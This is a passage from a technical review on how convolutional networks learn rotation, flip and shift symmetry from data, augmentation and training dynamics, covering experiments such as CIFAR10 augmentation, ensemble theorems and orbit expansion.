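Photographs contain edges and curves at every angle, so a network that needs curve detectors benefits from having them at many angles, even if every picture is upright. This fits the features that InceptionV1 repeats and the results of the digit experiment. Rotating the digits hardly changed the early layers' scores, because the strokes of an upright digit already run in many directions. Guth and Ménard found much the same filter patterns after training on random labels, which also suggests that the patterns come from the images rather than the task.

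None of this isolates the cause. A direct test would be to train a network on pictures whose contours run in only a few directions and then count the rotated copies among its filters. Gruver and colleagues varied the amount of training data and found that a larger dataset made one network without convolutions more equivariant to shifts. But a larger dataset contains more of every regularity, so this result doesn't show which one mattered.

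Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, point out that augmentation changes nothing if the data already contain each image and its transformed version equally often. Training images can already have this balance for left-right flips, which may explain why flipped training images lowered the GCNN barrier so little.

### Augmentation and width on CIFAR10

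Bruintjes and colleagues tested augmentation by training ResNet-44 networks on CIFAR10, three for each type of augmentation. They then shifted 2,000 test images diagonally by 1 to 16 pixels and computed the best-match score for every layer.

| Augmentation | What it does | Effect on equivariance to shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops | Shifts the image | Higher in middle and late layers and at the output |
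| RandAugment | Applies random operations, including shifts and rotations | Higher in middle and late layers and at the output |
| Horizontal flips | Mirrors the image | No clear effect |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another and mixes their labels | No clear gain, and lower in the middle layers |

So an augmentation that moves the image can change the hidden layers as well as the output. However, these scores are weak evidence about permutations. Equivariance and invariance to shifts were the same, as in the ImageNet networks, so features stayed in their channels. Convolution already provides most of this equivariance, and augmentation probably reduced the errors that strides and borders introduce. The flip result shows only that flipped training images don't make a network more equivariant to shifts. Bruintjes and colleagues did not measure whether flipped images produce mirrored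 channels.

The result for CutMix also seems to conflict with a finding by Gruver and colleagues. They found that an improved training recipe made a ResNeXt-50 more equivariant to shifts, and much of the recipe's benefit comes from CutMix and Mixup, a similar method that blends whole images. They call this surprising because neither method has an obvious connection to equivariance. The two results may not conflict, since the recipe changes several things at once and Gruver and colleagues measured the network's output for very small shifts.

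To test the effect of capacity, Bruintjes and colleagues trained WideResNet-40 networks with one, two, four and eight times the basic number of channels. The wider networks were less equivariant to shifts in their hidden layers but equally invariant at the output. Chance matches can't explain the lower equivariance, because they raise the scores of wider layers. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that a small network has to compress its representation, and that equivariant features do this efficiently.

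This probably does not carry over to mirrored or rotated copies. Equivariance to shifts needs no extra channels, but a mirrored pair needs two channels and a set of quarter turns needs four. A narrow network might therefore do better with one version of each of several features, as Bökman and Kahl argue for textures. Measuring flips and quarter turns in the same four networks would show whether this is so.

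### What symmetric data do to gradient descent

The argument for the GCNN barrier used the fact that mirrored starting weights lead to mirrored trained weights. The same calculation shows when symmetric weights stay symmetric. Write $\psi$ for all the kernels of a network, choose permutations that undo themselves for the hidden layers, and define the mirrored weights layer by layer as

$$S\psi=P_1\,\tau(\psi)\,P_0.$$

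Leaving strides aside, a classifier with weights $S\psi$ gives an image the same output that the original gives its mirror image. If $R(\psi)$ is the average error on the original images, the error on the mirrored ones is therefore $R(S\psi)$. Training on both minimises

$$L(\psi)=\tfrac12\big[R(\psi)+R(S\psi)\big].$$

Replacing $\psi$ with $S\psi$ only exchanges the two terms, so $L(S\psi)=L(\psi)$. Since $S$ merely reorders the weights, the gradient at the mirrored weights is the mirrored gradient. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ then satisfies

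$$S\psi-\eta\nabla L(S\psi)=S\big(\psi-\eta\nabla L(\psi)\big).$$

Mirroring the weights before the step gives the same result as mirroring them afterwards. So if the weights equal their mirror image before the step ($S\psi=\psi$), they still do after it. Nordenfors and colleagues prove this for a wide range of transformations and architectures. The main requirement is that transforming an allowed filter gives another allowed filter, which is true of square filters under quarter turns but not of L-shaped ones.

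The derivation works for any choice of permutations, so gradient descent preserves both symmetric filters and mirrored pairs, and the symmetry of the loss does not favour either. Random starting weights have no symmetric filters or mirrored pairs, so to explain how the structure emerges, we need a reason for asymmetric weights to move towards it.

### When symmetric weights are stable

Split the weights into a symmetric part $X=\tfrac12(\psi+S\psi)$ and the remainder $Y=\tfrac12(\psi-S\psi)$, which breaks the symmetry. Nordenfors and colleagues show that while $Y$ is small, $X$ moves almost as it would in a network with built-in symmetry, and $Y$ follows

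$$\frac{dY}{dt}\approx -H(X)\,Y,$$

where $H(X)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $X$. If the loss curves upwards in every direction that breaks the symmetry, small asymmetries die out. If it curves downwards in even one of them, an asymmetry in that direction grows exponentially.

A network with built-in symmetry always has $Y=0$, so it can't move in directions that change $Y$. Nordenfors and colleagues prove that it has the same symmetric stationary points (places where the gradient is zero) as an ordinary network trained with augmentation. Any of these points that is stable for the ordinary network is also stable for the built-in version, but some are stable only for the built-in version.

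A made-up loss with two weights shows how. Suppose that mirroring swaps $u$ and $v$, and that

$$L(u,v)=(uv)^2+(u+v-1)^2.$$

If we force $u=v$, training settles at $u=v\approx0.45$, where the loss is about 0.05. Moving slightly off this point, to $u=s+d$ and $v=s-d$ with $s\approx0.45$, changes the loss by $d^4-2s^2d^2$, which is negative for small $d$. The weights therefore move away from the symmetric point and end at (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the loss is zero. These two solutions are mirror images of each other, and neither is symmetric.

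Nordenfors and colleagues measured the drift on MNIST. They trained 90 small convolutional networks with filters constrained to be unchanged by quarter turns, then removed the constraint and continued training on rotated digits. In the networks that met the theorem's conditions, the weights were only about $10^{-7}$ from exact symmetry after 50 passes through the data, using the full dataset for each step of gradient descent. With random batches of 25 or 100 images, the distance levelled off at about $10^{-3}$. With one image per step, the weights drifted far from symmetry. A small batch seldom contains all four rotations of a digit, so a single step can break the symmetry even though the average step does not.

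Each filter in this experiment started with symmetric weights. The experiment shows that such filters can stay symmetric through ordinary training, but not that training would produce them from asymmetric ones. It also did not test whether separate channels learn rotated copies of the same filter.

### A symmetric stage that does not last

In *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (October 2026), Mori and Weber give an exact analysis of a convolutional model with a similar instability. A fixed "teacher" network with a single filter generates the labels, and a "student" network of the same kind learns to reproduce them. The input is a ring of positions, each holding $D$ random numbers, where $D$ is very large.

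Suppose the teacher's filter covers one position and the student's covers three. Because the output sums over the whole ring, the student can match the teacher's output exactly by placing the teacher's weights in its left, middle or right slot and setting the other two to zero. Reversing the order of the slots swaps the left and right solutions and leaves the middle one unchanged.

Mori and Weber show that the learning dynamics preserve symmetry under this reversal. Random starting weights are almost symmetric in this sense, with deviations of about $D^{-1/2}$. The student first reaches a symmetric state in which it still makes errors, and its progress stalls. This state is unstable, and the deviations grow as $e^{\kappa\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the number of examples divided by $D$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. They become large when

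$$D^{-1/2}e^{\kappa\alpha}\approx1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\approx\frac{\ln D}{2\kappa}.$$

The student then moves quickly to a perfect solution. When $D$ is large, this is always the left or the right one, even though the middle one is symmetric and equally accurate. If the student's filter is the same size as the teacher's, the only perfect solution is symmetric, and the student reaches it without stalling.

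Symmetric dynamics can lead to a symmetric filter or away from one, depending on the solutions available. The model has only one filter, so it can't form a mirrored pair, and Mori and Weber do not address paired channels. The symmetry also concerns how strongly each slot overlaps with the teacher's weights, a looser condition than exact mirror symmetry of the filter.

### Averages over many networks

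In the two-weight example, training would not reach a symmetric solution in any single run. But if the random starting weights favour neither side, half of the runs end at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), so their average is symmetric. Several theorems about ensembles are based on this idea. An ensemble is a collection of networks trained from different random starts whose outputs are averaged.

Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that the average over infinitely many, infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the training set contains every transformed version of each image. In this limit, the average output for an image is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on how similar the image is to each training image. Rotating the image has the same effect as reordering the training images, since every rotated version is in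 the set. A rotated image keeps its label, so the sum doesn't change. (The permutation in this proof reorders training examples, not channels.)

Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, removed the need for infinite width and allowed random batches with random transformations. For flips, their argument takes one line. Write $f_\psi$ for a classifier with weights $\psi$, and $\mathbb E$ for the average over all training runs:

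$$\mathbb E\,f_\psi(\tau x)=\mathbb E\,f_{S\psi}(x)=\mathbb E\,f_\psi(x).$$

The first step is the definition of the mirrored weights. The second holds because training is equally likely to produce $\psi$ and $S\psi$ if they were equally likely at the start, as they are with the usual random initialization.

*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels (2024)* shows that, at infinite width, the average over ordinary networks trained with augmentation is the same function as the average over suitable GCNNs, which have the symmetry built in, apart from small corrections that depend on the learning rate.

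Single networks can be far from equivariant. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5×5 grid of magnetic spins, which does not change when the grid turns by 90 degrees. On inputs unlike the training data, an ensemble's predictions varied under rotation by about 0.8 percent of a typical energy, compared with 82 percent for single networks. They also trained convolutional networks on pictures of clothes in four orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, an ensemble of 100 networks gave 3.85 of the four rotations the same label as the unrotated digit, compared with 3.41 for a single network.

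These theorems do not explain permuted filters within a single network. They also hold before training, when the average over networks is already invariant but a random layer contains no mirrored pairs.

The two may be connected, though this is speculative. A wide layer is itself a collection of channels with random starting weights. Suppose that ten channels become dog-head detectors, and that each independently comes to detect left-facing or right-facing heads with equal probability. The chance that all ten detect the same orientation is only 1 in 512, compared with 1 in 2 for two channels. By this reasoning, wider layers should be more likely to contain both versions, the opposite of the trend that Bruintjes and colleagues found for shifts.

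The channels of a real network do not learn independently, which may help mirrored pairs form. Once a left-facing detector exists, a right-facing one reduces the error on mirrored images more than another left-facing one would. This does not guarantee that the copies match closely or that every channel has a partner. An invariance loss directly penalizes the network for treating an image and its mirror image differently, which is probably why it lowered the GCNN barrier much more than augmentation did.

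### Inserting rotated copies

If symmetric weights tend to stay symmetric, one can impose the symmetry and then continue training as usual. Dong and colleagues tried this in June 2026 with Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value and average their predictions over weights sampled from these distributions. In theory, such a network can reach the symmetry of an ensemble in one training run.

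Their method, orbit expansion, has two stages:

1. Train a network with a quarter of the intended number of channels.
2. Replace each filter with a 4×4 block of rotated versions of it, which gives the network its full width. Then continue training with no constraint on the weights.

A GCNN derives each such block from four stored filters, whereas orbit expansion starts it from one.

Dong and colleagues compared this with two ways of making a full-width network symmetric. One averages each filter with its rotated versions, which makes every filter symmetric. The other averages the filters within each block to give them the pattern of a GCNN. The networks trained for 500 epochs on 5,000 pictures of clothes, each in four orientations. The table shows the results for interventions after 20 epochs. Agreement is the share of the four orientations that receive the most common label.

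| Method | Accuracy | Agreement between orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 79.0% | 0.927 |
| Symmetric filters | 78.6% | 0.952 |
| GCNN pattern by averaging | 78.5% | 0.931 |
| Orbit expansion | 80.4% | 0.966 |

Orbit expansion was the only method that improved both accuracy and agreement. It worked almost as well when Dong and colleagues expanded the network before any training, reaching 80.4 percent accuracy and an agreement of 0.963. So most of the benefit came from starting with rotated copies of the filters, even untrained ones.

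The advantage lasted through 480 epochs of unconstrained training, which suggests that rotated copies are fairly stable once they exist. But Dong and colleagues measured only the outputs and did not check whether the filters still matched at the end. They do not establish why orbit expansion did so much better than averaging into a GCNN pattern, but suggest that the extra repetition within each block makes the symmetry more stable.

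The optimizer also matters. With AdamW, which scales each weight's update separately, inserting the symmetry earlier made the final network *less* equivariant. Dong and colleagues explain that, because of this scaling, mirroring before a training step no longer gives the same result as mirroring after it. That explanation seems incomplete, because the transformation here only reorders the weights, and scaling each weight by its own gradient history is compatible with reordering as long as the histories are reordered too. Random batches are a more likely source of the asymmetry, and AdamW may amplify it by enlarging the updates of weights with small gradients.

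### Classes that training shows in only some orientations

Augmentation normally transforms every class. A network that has learned rotation as a general rule should also recognise a class in an orientation it has seen only for other classes. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested this with handwritten digits in eight orientations. They removed the upright version of one digit from the training set, kept all eight orientations of the others, and tested the networks on the missing version.

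A convolutional network, a fully connected network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing orientation than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not help, but using more, and therefore more closely spaced, orientations did.

Perin and Deny explain this with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which predictions depend on similarity to the training images. The network correctly classifies an upright 5 that was left out of training only if that 5 resembles a slightly turned 5 more than it resembles other upright digits. This requires classes that look different and orientations that are close together. With eight orientations, the nearest training version of the missing 5 is 45 degrees away, and with 32 it would be about 11 degrees. When the network succeeds, it does so by interpolating between neighbouring orientations, without having learned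 a rule about rotation.

Flips should be a hard case because they have no intermediate steps. An exact GCNN would not have this difficulty, since its output for an image determines its output for the mirrored image, whatever the class. The failure therefore suggests that ordinary training does not produce complete sets of copies in every layer. It doesn't rule out copies in early layers, whose curves and edges serve all classes, since later layers may combine those copies differently for each class.

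Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their design does not already include. This is too strong a claim about hidden structure, because networks trained with an invariance loss learn near-perfect mirrored filters. The conclusion is better supported if it is limited to extending a symmetry to new classes, but the experiments used only digits, and the theory assumes networks whose features do not change during training.

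### Learning a symmetry or building it in

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether building in the structure still helps large networks if training can produce much of it by itself. They trained networks to predict how several rigid objects move as they fall and collide, comparing an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant by design to shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions. They varied the training computation from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations.

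The equivariant transformer had a lower error than the ordinary network at every compute budget, and its advantage stayed about the same as the budget grew. It also needed less data, but augmenting the training set with transformed examples largely closed this gap, provided that the ordinary network made enough passes through the data. Even with plenty of data, the ordinary network needed more computation to reach the same accuracy.

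These budgets count theoretical operations. Two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and the equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently. The physics is also exactly symmetric once the direction of gravity is part of the input, whereas photographs have only approximate symmetries. Brehmer and colleagues acknowledge that developers of recent models for protein folding and molecular shapes dropped equivariant designs because they found no benefit.

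For images, the most relevant later result is that of Bökman, Nordström and Kahl in 2025, whose flip-equivariant classifiers mainly saved computation.

Mori and Weber calculated exactly how much having to learn a symmetry slows training, though the symmetry they studied was under shifts. They compared their convolutional student with one that has a separate filter at each of $P$ positions and must learn to make the filters agree. When the positions are statistically independent, both students follow the same learning curve, but the convolutional one moves along it exactly $P$ times faster. Each example updates its shared filter using every position, while a separate filter is updated using only its own.

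Neighbouring positions in natural images are correlated, which reduces the advantage of a shared filter. With a correlation of 0.5 between positions and the same learning rate for both students, the student with separate filters learned faster. When Mori and Weber chose the best learning rate for each student and length of training, separate filters had the lower error in short runs and the shared filter had the lower error in long ones. A similar calculation for flips would need at least two channels that can exchange places, which their single-filter model does not have.
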